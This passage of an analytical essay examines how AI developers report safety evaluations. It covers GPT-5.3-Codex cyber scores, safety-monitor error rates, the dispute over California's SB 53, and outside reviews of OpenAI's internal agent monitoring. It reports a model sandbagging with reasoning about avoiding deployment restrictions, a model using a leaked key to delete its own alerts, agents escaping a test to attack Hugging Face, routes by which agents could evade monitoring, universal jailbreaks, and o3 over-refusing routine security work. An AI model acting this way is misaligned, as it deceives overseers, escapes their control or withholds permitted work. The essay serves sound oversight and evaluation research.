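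OpenAI left out six of the benchmark's 40 tasks because of infrastructure problems. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.5% if it had failed all six and 91.5% if it had solved them all. Naming the missing tasks would let others judge which score is more likely.

On Cyber Range, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, or 80%, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counts as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on only one attempt in ten would pass a scenario 81% of the time, so the score measures whether the model can complete a scenario at all. That is a reasonable choice for a test of dangerous capability, but publishing the number of successful attempts per scenario would also have shown how reliably the model succeeds.

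The Leaked Token scenario shows why the version of each task matters. According to the card's table, GPT-5.2-Codex passed it and GPT-5.3-Codex failed. But OpenAI had found an unintended weakness in the scenario during the GPT-5.2-Codex release and patched it, and doesn't say whether GPT-5.2-Codex passed before or after the patch. Without that pass, the model's score falls to 47%. The card's text also lists a different model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as the one that passed, although the published totals agree with the table.

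OpenAI deserves credit for describing two further flaws that GPT-5.3-Codex found in the range, since readers could not have learned about them from the final scores alone. In both cases, a logging service exposed secrets. In one scenario, the model used a key from a log to delete the alerts it had triggered, then retrieved the target file's hidden string. After OpenAI closed the gap, the model no longer passed. In the other scenario, the model still passed after the repair, this time by the intended route.

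A third cyber test uses public capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI made 16 attempts at each and recorded "the pass@12 metric over the best set of rollouts", where a rollout is one attempt. This could mean that OpenAI used the formula of Chen and colleagues, or that it picked the best 12 attempts. If one of the 16 attempts succeeds, the formula gives a pass@12 of 0.75, because a random set of 12 attempts has a 75% chance of including the success. Picking the best 12 gives a score of 1. In the card, OpenAI doesn't make clear which rule it used or give the number of challenges.

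OpenAI doesn't say whether its published cyber scores count refusals as successes. In the biology section, it says that it counts them that way when deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so that a cautious model doesn't look incapable.

### Scores that need their context

Irregular, a security company, tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex, and its entry in the system card includes details missing from the descriptions of OpenAI's own tests. Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns, set reasoning effort to the highest level, enabled web search, and told the agent to resume when it gave up.

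| Irregular's test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 86% | 68% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| Evasion of defences | 53% | 52% | 53% |

Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex tool and the two older models in its own harness, which we know only because the card names both harnesses. These figures therefore compare the software around the models as well as the models themselves, so they don't establish that the new model was no better at attacking than GPT-5.2-Thinking.

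The card also reports tests of the monitor that screens conversations about cybersecurity. It had a recall of 77.8% and a precision of 37.1% on user prompts, and 88.8% and 24.1% on the model's responses. Roughly three out of four responses it flagged were false alarms. The examples, labelled by security experts, were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't describe ordinary traffic. A faster classifier first selects conversations about cybersecurity for the monitor, and it catches at least 90% of them. This figure and the monitor's recall come from different data, so multiplying them doesn't reliably give the recall of the whole system.

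Testers hired to break the monitor spent 3,526 hours on it. They found six universal jailbreaks, methods that each got forbidden content past the monitor for all six example requests. They also found 132 other cases that the monitor should have blocked. They worked with earlier models, from GPT-5.2-Thinking to GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI changed the monitor's configuration during the tests. OpenAI discloses this and thinks the newer model would probably not change the results much.

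The UK's AISI also developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours, with a score of "0.778 pass@200". This score is the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. A reader who overlooked "pass@200" might mistake it for a 78% success rate per attempt, but if every request were equally hard, that rate would be about 0.75%. The finding is still serious if nobody suspends the account first, because software can make 200 attempts quickly.

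Even a plainly named score can mislead readers who don't know what the tasks were. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) repeats a test of whether agents avoid destroying users' work, on which GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88. In a second test, agents had to undo their own changes after long sessions while leaving the user's changes alone. GPT-5.3-Codex preserved the user's work in 8% of these cases, compared with 53% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A reader who took 0.88 as the chance that the agent would keep their files safe would have greatly overestimated that chance for long sessions.

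The later card includes some details that the earlier one omitted. For malicious cyber requests, OpenAI reports that 97.8% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses were not unsafe in real usage, compared with 98.7% on synthetic data. It warns that its tests for prompt injection, in which hostile instructions arrive through a tool, use some of the training data, so they don't show how the model would handle new attacks. OpenAI also explains that the scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from those published at launch, but it doesn't name the versions, so an outsider still can't tell which model each score belongs to.

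An academic test of Codestral, an open-weight model, on DualGauge is closer to fully documented. Pathak and colleagues published the tasks, the prompts, the judge's error rate, and the average cost of a run. Their paper gives two different values for Codestral's score, but outsiders can check both against the released records.

### Which omissions the usual reasons justify

OpenAI says it keeps its public account of safeguards brief to prevent misuse, because the internal report it summarises contains details that could help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold successful jailbreaks, transcripts of attacks and the monitor's exact rules. It doesn't justify leaving out the number of test requests, the date or the confidence interval, because attackers can't use them. The monitor's miss rate is a harder case, since attackers can use it to estimate how persistent they need to be, yet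 OpenAI published it.

Developers also have reason to fear that others will train on published tasks and answers. Publishing the settings doesn't carry this risk, because a model can't improve its score by learning that the evaluator allowed 16 attempts or a certain amount of memory.

Trade secrets could cover internal prompts, custom harnesses and perhaps the cost of running a test, but hardly the name of a snapshot or the reasoning effort if customers choose both in each request.

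Pressure to release quickly is a bigger problem for fields that require extra work. The harness already has the settings, dates, failed runs and token counts, so a script can print them. Having experts label several hundred responses to measure a judge's error rate takes longer. OpenAI published the cards for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking four weeks apart, and the labeling could take up much of that time. A developer in a hurry can write "error rate not measured" and add the figure later.

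Guidelines for research on human-computer interaction by Navarro and colleagues recommend disclosing prompts selectively, according to how central each one is to the paper's claims. Baltes and colleagues prefer fuller disclosure but let authors put some of it in supplementary material. The second approach suits system cards better because the card can stay short if each score links to its record. Few people will read all 13 fields for each of 50 scores, but those who check the details can do so on everyone else's behalf.

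### Coding products built on another company's model

A company that builds a coding assistant on GPT-5.3-Codex can't rely on OpenAI's system card alone, because much of what the card describes is specific to OpenAI's own product. In the cloud version of Codex, the agent works in an isolated container with network access off by default. On a user's computer, it runs in a sandbox and can edit files only in the current project, unless the user permits more. Another company's assistant could use the same model with an open network connection and access to the whole disk.

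Prompts also differ between products. OpenAI trained the model not to undo users' changes, and added instructions to its command-line tool so that the agent asks about conflicting edits. An assistant that uses the same model without those instructions might destroy more work. Enforcement can differ too. Companies that use the model through OpenAI's API can attach an identifier for each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one abusive user instead of the whole account, but the card presents this as optional.

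The makers of such products don't need to repeat every test of the underlying model. They could cite the developer's card for the snapshot and its capabilities, then publish their own entries for safeguards, prompts, harness and environment. They should also rerun the tests that depend on those entries, such as whether the agent deletes files, since the model's developer can't test a product that somebody else configures.

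## What developers owe when they publish safety claims

Even a fully documented score is only a test result. Developers use these scores to support much broader claims, such as "safe to deploy", and readers often see the claim without the reasoning that connects it to the score.

### From a test score to "safe to deploy"

Suppose a developer sends its coding agent 1,000 requests for malicious code, and the agent helps with four of them. The developer announces that the agent resists 99.6% of malicious requests and is safe to deploy. Each step from the four failures to that announcement adds an assumption:

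| Claim | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|
| On these 1,000 requests, this version helped four times | The oracle judged the answers correctly |
| The agent rarely helps attackers in real use | The requests resemble the ones attackers send |
| It rarely helps even determined attackers | The testers tried as hard as an attacker would |
| The product behaves the same way | The tested version is the released one |
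| The few failures won't cause serious harm | Monitors, access limits and account bans catch what the model lets through |
| The product is safe to deploy | The remaining harm is small enough to accept |

If each of the four assumptions in the middle rows independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 66%.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex acknowledges limits on the first of those four, that the tasks represent real use. It says that capture-the-flag challenges follow scripted attack paths, that CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and that OpenAI's Cyber Range has no defenders who might interrupt an attack. It concludes that excelling on all three tests is necessary but not sufficient for a model to count as High in cybersecurity. I agree that it isn't sufficient, but making it necessary is less cautious than it sounds. A model that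 was very good at attacking operating systems but only average at attacking websites could miss the CVE-Bench threshold, and would then stay below High unless other evidence persuaded OpenAI's reviewers to make an exception.

The released version of a model can differ from the tested one even when both have the same name. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated classifiers send suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. This may protect the public, but an outside researcher who runs a cyber test could be measuring GPT-5.2 instead. The request logs show which model answered, so the researcher has to check them for every task.

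Safeguards can also fail in ways that the usual tests don't cover. For example, an attacker may split a campaign into small steps that each look harmless, a risk that OpenAI lists as "under-studied." A test that scores requests one at a time can't detect this.

The last row of the table is a judgement about values as well as facts. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, advises whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A finding that the safeguards suffice therefore means that OpenAI considers harm on that scale sufficiently unlikely. It doesn't rule out smaller harms, such as the agent tampering with a customer's files or writing an insecure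 login page.

### Why failing to find a capability is weaker evidence

A working exploit shows that the model can write that exploit, at least under the conditions of the test. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, but it may also have refused or run out of tokens, or its container may have crashed.

Suppose a test detects a dangerous capability 60% of the time when the model has it. When the model lacks it, the test still reports it 2% of the time, for instance because the answer leaked into a log. A reader who begins by thinking the capability is as likely as not should update as follows:

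after a success: 0.5 × 0.60 / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 97%

after a failure: 0.5 × 0.40 / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 29%

A model that succeeds at the test is almost certainly dangerous, though a failure still leaves a substantial chance that the model is dangerous. If the test detected the capability 99% of the time, a failure would be strong evidence of safety, reducing that chance to about 1%. But evaluators seldom know the detection rate, because measuring it requires models they already know have the capability.

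The number of attempts matters too. If a model fails all n independent attempts at a task, the highest success rate per attempt that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 16 attempts that OpenAI allows on a Cyber Range scenario, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 17%. A model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts, and OpenAI would then record a fail. An attacker who tried the same model 100 times would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

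A model may also deliberately underperform, which evaluators call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that the model sometimes sandbagged on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, its written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment. When a model sandbags, the Preparedness Framework calls for finding a method that overcomes it or assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. The framework also treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound. To reduce the gap between measured and actual capability, it calls for testing with the highest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses.

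This asymmetry applies to claims about whether something can happen at all, not to claims about rates. A test can overestimate the share of login pages with SQL injection vulnerabilities as easily as underestimate it.

### Duties that follow from these gaps

A developer should first limit the claim to what the test can support. In the card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI wrote that the model "does not reach High capability" in cybersecurity. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it wrote that it could not rule out High capability, which suits this kind of evidence much better. OpenAI could have written that the earlier model did not pass the thresholds on its tests, which readers could not have mistaken for proof of inability.

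Developers should include unfavourable results in the document as well. Choosing the best of five runs would raise a typical agent's expected score by about 1.7 points, given the standard deviation of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found. Leaving out whole tests can mislead readers much more. OpenAI published an unwelcome result from Apollo Research, which instructed models to sabotage the training of another model. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.75. Apollo Research warned that gains like this weaken any safety argument based mainly on a model's inability to do harm. If developers announced their tests in advance, readers could notice when a result was missing.

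A company that tests a product it wants to sell has an unavoidable conflict of interest. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky added that he didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls because of it. Outsiders can't easily check that, but they can judge the risk if a developer says who chose the tests, who paid any outside testers and whether the company could block publication. Critics should be just as open about their own interests. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies and is a party to the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

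Changes to a model can make old results irrelevant. The Preparedness Framework calls for new testing of every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and of incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The second rule is hard to apply because somebody has to test an update to discover that its capabilities have increased that much.

Gallagher describes a possible failure of this kind at Google. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week after the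 update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on that model. The inference is plausible but unproven. Google could have prevented the dispute by publishing the further tests with the update.

A developer that sets a threshold also needs to say which models it covers. xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a score of 71.9% and said that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. There may be good reasons to exempt coding models, although a coding agent that misreports its work can do damage. xAI should have given those reasons in the framework, before it had a model that needed the exemption.

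Developers need to correct their mistakes where readers of the original claim will see the correction. A useful correction identifies the fault, lists the affected published scores, and gives the corrected values, or withdraws the scores if nobody can rescore the outputs. If a developer silently replaces a number, writers who quoted the old one will seem to have made an error. If a faulty test supported a decision to release a model, the developer should also say whether the decision still stands.

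### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

When OpenAI published the GPT-5.3-Codex card on 5 February 2026, it had no definitive proof that the model had High capability in cybersecurity. It treated the model as High as a precaution because the model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three cyber tests. OpenAI says the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, lacked the required consistency, but the two models' scores were too close to tell apart on CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI associates with consistency. The same precaution might well have been warranted for GPT-5.2-Codex.

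The argument that followed was about what the High designation obliged OpenAI to do. The Preparedness Framework sets this out in a table, and the row for High cyber capability has three parts:

- The capability threshold is that the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, by automating either complete attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.
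- The associated risks are more numerous cyberattacks and, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that gets past OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitors.
- The safeguards include security controls, protection against misuse, and protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment.

Protection against misalignment means measures against a model that itself deceives people or sabotages their work, whatever its users want. The entry that requires it doesn't mention autonomy.

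The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January, by releasing the model without these safeguards. OpenAI denied this, saying that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. In a note in the card, it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

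OpenAI's reading has some merit. The row describes only one danger from a misaligned model, and that danger depends on autonomy, so the safeguard would have little to prevent if the model lacked autonomy. The framework also labels the entries in the last column "guidelines", and staff are supposed to choose safeguards by working out how harm could happen in a particular deployment.

The critics' reading fits the text better, though. The framework states the requirement without a condition, and it lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims a developer might make to show that it has controlled the risk from a misaligned model. This suggests that OpenAI would argue in its report on safeguards that the model lacked autonomy, and supply the evidence there, rather than skip the safeguards because it believed the model lacked autonomy.

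Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its position depends on a finding that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and the evidence for that was weak. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as Terminal-Bench and on its own experts' judgement. Some results in the card do support the finding. For example, the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of work, and OpenAI itself wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

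The framework's definitions make the negative finding even harder to defend. A model has long-range autonomy if it can carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. One way for a model to be High in cybersecurity is to automate a complete cyber operation, an ability that OpenAI said it could not rule out in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI applied a precautionary standard to cyber capability but asked for positive evidence of autonomy. Long-range autonomy also includes deceiving people when an attack requires it, but the two definitions overlap so much that it is difficult to see how OpenAI could dismiss autonomy when it could not rule out the cyber capability.

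OpenAI had some protection in place, because it had been monitoring models used inside the company for five months. It said the results suggested a low propensity for misalignment. But the monitoring reviewed the models' actions only afterward, and OpenAI wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. If the critics' reading is correct, OpenAI had not met its own requirement.

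It is unclear whether that broke the law. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding on GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have become public since.

The dispute revived in July, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, reportedly operating on their own for days. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that OpenAI could no longer cite a lack of autonomy. The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased system, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February. It does mean that OpenAI's narrower reading would probably require the safeguards for the later models.

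California then began a wider case against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on 29 September and sued in November over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own policies, and says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem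 that every major laboratory has identified. These are allegations, and the court may never need to decide what the framework required in February.

### What the law requires

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, but sets no safety standards of its own. The law defines such a risk as an incident that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the one in OpenAI's framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act add their own duties. A Code of Practice gives developers one way to comply with the European rules on general-purpose models.

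| Law | What the public gets | What regulators get | Repeating the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Summaries of risks from internal use, and reports of serious incidents | No duty to publish prompts, settings or outputs |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Information about the developer's safety framework | Reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | The 2025 bill required records that would allow it |
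| AI Act and Code | Under the Code, summaries where these help to reduce systemic risk | Technical documentation, including evaluation results, and fuller reports under the Code | The Code asks for reproducible evaluations |

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for third parties to replicate them, for as long as the model was in use plus five years. No other provision in these laws came as close to requiring the records that a second team needs. Governor Kathy Hochul then agreed with legislators to rewrite the act on the model of SB 53, which has no such clause. Developers and researchers therefore shouldn't rely on descriptions of the 2025 bill or assume that the replication duty survived.

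SB 53's narrower rule on records lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security. The developer must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of material it removed and why. This description resembles the entry for withheld items in a good test record. The rule helps an investigator, who can ask for the missing text later, much more than it helps another research team.

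The European Code says the most about reproducibility. It asks signatories to make their evaluations of systemic risks valid and reproducible, so that others could obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. But a developer can do this without publishing the materials, because the detailed report goes to the European Commission's AI Office. The office may therefore be able to repeat a test even if outside researchers can read only a summary of it.

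The rules on false statements are also split between the public and regulators. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about a developer's compliance with its own framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception could matter in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The card's introduction says that the High designation activated "the associated safeguards", which a reader could take to include the safeguards against misalignment. If OpenAI sincerely and reasonably read its framework differently, the sentence might be lawful. But OpenAI would still have to follow the framework, because the exception covers only statements.

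New York's amended act also penalises false statements. The AI Act allows fines for giving regulators incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when they request it. A developer's statements to European customers about its product fall mainly under general consumer law.

SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation is small for a company like OpenAI, whose valuation Gallagher puts at $730 billion. The larger problem is that enforcing companies' own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Gallagher reports that, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework with far less detail than its voluntary policy. The legal obligations come from the less detailed document, so a regulator could find that Anthropic had complied fully without learning whether it had kept the more demanding commitments in its voluntary policy. The policy analyst Dean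 Ball has defended the law's flexibility, arguing that the technology changes too quickly for legislators to specify the best tests. He may be right about the tests, but the need to report the number of attempts, the model version and the date hardly changes with the technology. A law could require developers to publish these details without prescribing any particular benchmark.

Most claims about code-generating systems fall outside these rules. If a company advertises that its assistant writes secure code, and the assistant produces code vulnerable to SQL injection, the harm will rarely approach 50 deaths or $1 billion. Customers and attorneys general would have to use ordinary law on misleading business practices, as California has done in its suit against OpenAI. A court would then need the test records to compare what the company told people with what its tests had shown.

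## Checks by outside evaluators

Outside evaluators usually see only what the developer agrees to show them, so they can check only some of the developer's claims. A court, by contrast, can order a company to hand over its test records.

### What each kind of access can confirm

| Access | Claims an evaluator can confirm | Claims an evaluator can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released product or API responded on the day of the test | Why it refused, how an unreleased model behaves, what happens inside the company |
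| Pre-release model | What the model did in tests before launch | That the developer released the same version |
| Model without safeguards | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | That the product's safeguards work |
| Internal records | That the developer's evidence supports its conclusion | That the developer supplied all the relevant records |
| Work inside the company | That a safeguard exists and covers what the developer says it covers | Anything outside the agreed scope, or changed after the evaluators leave |

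Suppose a developer claims its coding agent can't write working exploits. An outsider with an ordinary account asks for one and gets a refusal. This doesn't show whether the model can write one, and the refusal could even have come from a classifier in front of the model. A version without safeguards is much better for testing this claim, because the model will usually try. But if the developer claims it would notice its own agents misbehaving, testing the model doesn't help, because the monitoring software and its records are inside the company.

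For the June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards, and the raw chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before it answers). Raw reasoning can help an evaluator tell whether a model was unable to do a task or held back. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR discloses this at the start, but readers can't know what it would have written without the approval requirement.

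Four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In an opening statement worth copying, METR says that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

An evaluator can also review a developer's written evidence without running any tests. OpenAI had accidentally graded models on their written reasoning during training, which could teach a model to hide what it intends to do. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research examined OpenAI's analysis of the consequences and mostly agreed with it. A reviewer can find a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence but would struggle to notice an experiment that the developer left out.

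Internal records can also show that a public statement left something out. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR read the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public wording was consistent with all of this, but it did not show how close the estimate was to two, and no test of a public Claude model would have revealed that.

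### The METR and Redwood review of OpenAI's monitoring

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it said that monitoring of its internal models suggested a low propensity for misalignment. The strength of that evidence depends on the quality of the monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested that monitoring from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They wanted to know what fraction of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored, and whether an agent could in principle disable or subvert the monitoring.

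The outside evaluators had access to OpenAI's internal code and documentation and to the monitors' prompts and settings. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers, then wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's research and security staff.

According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, METR estimated that the system could monitor 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents, counting only agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as strong. The other 6% to 25% was outside the system. A monitor can also miss misconduct in the traffic it covers. If it caught 80% of that misconduct, and misconduct was equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic, OpenAI would catch 60% to 75% of the total. That share would be lower if an agent could move its work to an unmonitored route.

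The researchers also found several ways agents could have avoided monitoring or security restrictions, but these findings aren't evidence that any agent did so.

The public knows much less about the review than OpenAI does. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, CNA reports. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions, although they could in some earlier evaluations. They reported vulnerabilities that existed in July. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this. Retesting known vulnerabilities should take far less time than finding them, so OpenAI could have asked for a retest without adding much work.

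The results also apply only to the system as it was up to and including 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding it during the review, and a later team could repeat the measurement only if OpenAI had kept the old version.

An earlier review at Anthropic was easier to relate to public claims, because readers can look up the claims METR was testing. In March, METR (2026) reported that Rein had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which have since been patched. METR concluded that none of them severely undermined the major claims in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Sabotage Risk Report.

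Outside evaluators may be given access but too little time to use it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three outside researchers investigated for a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". With more time, they could have checked more of that analysis themselves.

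### From short visits to embedded assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The first agreements followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which studies how AI systems behave) and Goodfire (which analyses models' internal workings).

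| Assessor | What it will examine | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with restrictions on whom they can talk to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about internal-only models |
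| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

These terms give assessors much less access than an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

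The questions evaluators examine matter as much as the access they get. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That was the issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, so these assessments wouldn't settle a similar dispute today.

The rules on publication seem better than in July, at least for Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can say how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded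 Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights. They let readers distinguish questions the team answered from those it couldn't examine.

According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR*, six METR employees will get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk evaluation team, except for user data, legal information and details of the models' architecture. Evaluators must be independent, so they cannot own shares in Anthropic or take funding from it. METR will publish an analysis of risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can request redactions only in categories defined beforehand. How well the arrangement works will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets those categories.

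### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with far less access than METR and Redwood later had. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API. For Anthropic, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini through OpenAI's public API and reported the results in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so the tests could run.

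Anthropic's most labour-intensive test used one Claude model to simulate the user and the environment, and another to score the conversations. Bowman and colleagues averaged the scores over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often more willing than the other models to help with harmful requests. Harmful requests in the test included developing spyware. The o3 model inappropriately refused requests, such as routine security work, in about 4% of conversations, compared with under 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

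Both companies warned against precise comparisons, and they were right to do so. Their tests had several features that could favour one side:

- OpenAI's testers had developed some multi-turn attacks against OpenAI's own models and then replayed them to Claude. Claude did better than o3, as OpenAI had expected, since an attack tuned to one model may fail on another.
- In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models matched o3 only once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.
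- Anthropic used Claude Opus 4 to score both companies' models. The judge normally didn't see which model it was scoring, but it could still have preferred answers that resembled its own. A second judge from another developer would have helped to check this.
- Anthropic ran its behavioural test on Claude without extended reasoning, while o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models.

Bowman and colleagues also say that the absolute scores mean little, because they depend on 250 "fairly arbitrary" starting prompts. The exchange can confirm that a model sometimes shows a behavior in a difficult simulated situation, but not how often customers will see it, and it is weak evidence for small differences between models.

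Neither company could have learned through the other's API whether the other's internal monitoring had gaps. But outsiders could do more with the exchange than with the METR and Redwood review. The models were public, and Anthropic was working to release several of its testing tools and tasks, so another team could run similar tests as long as the companies kept serving the models.

The companies also had incentives that an evaluator with no competing product would not have. Each stood to gain from finding faults in its rival's models, but knew that the rival was testing its own. They exchanged results before publication, which Bowman and colleagues say was to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings.

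### Commercial testers

Security companies also test models and publish the results. Readers need the same details from them as from developers, above all the tasks, prompts and outputs. The public descriptions of three recent tests include these details:

| | Veracode, October 2026 | Booz Allen Hamilton, May 2026 trials | Gray Swan, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
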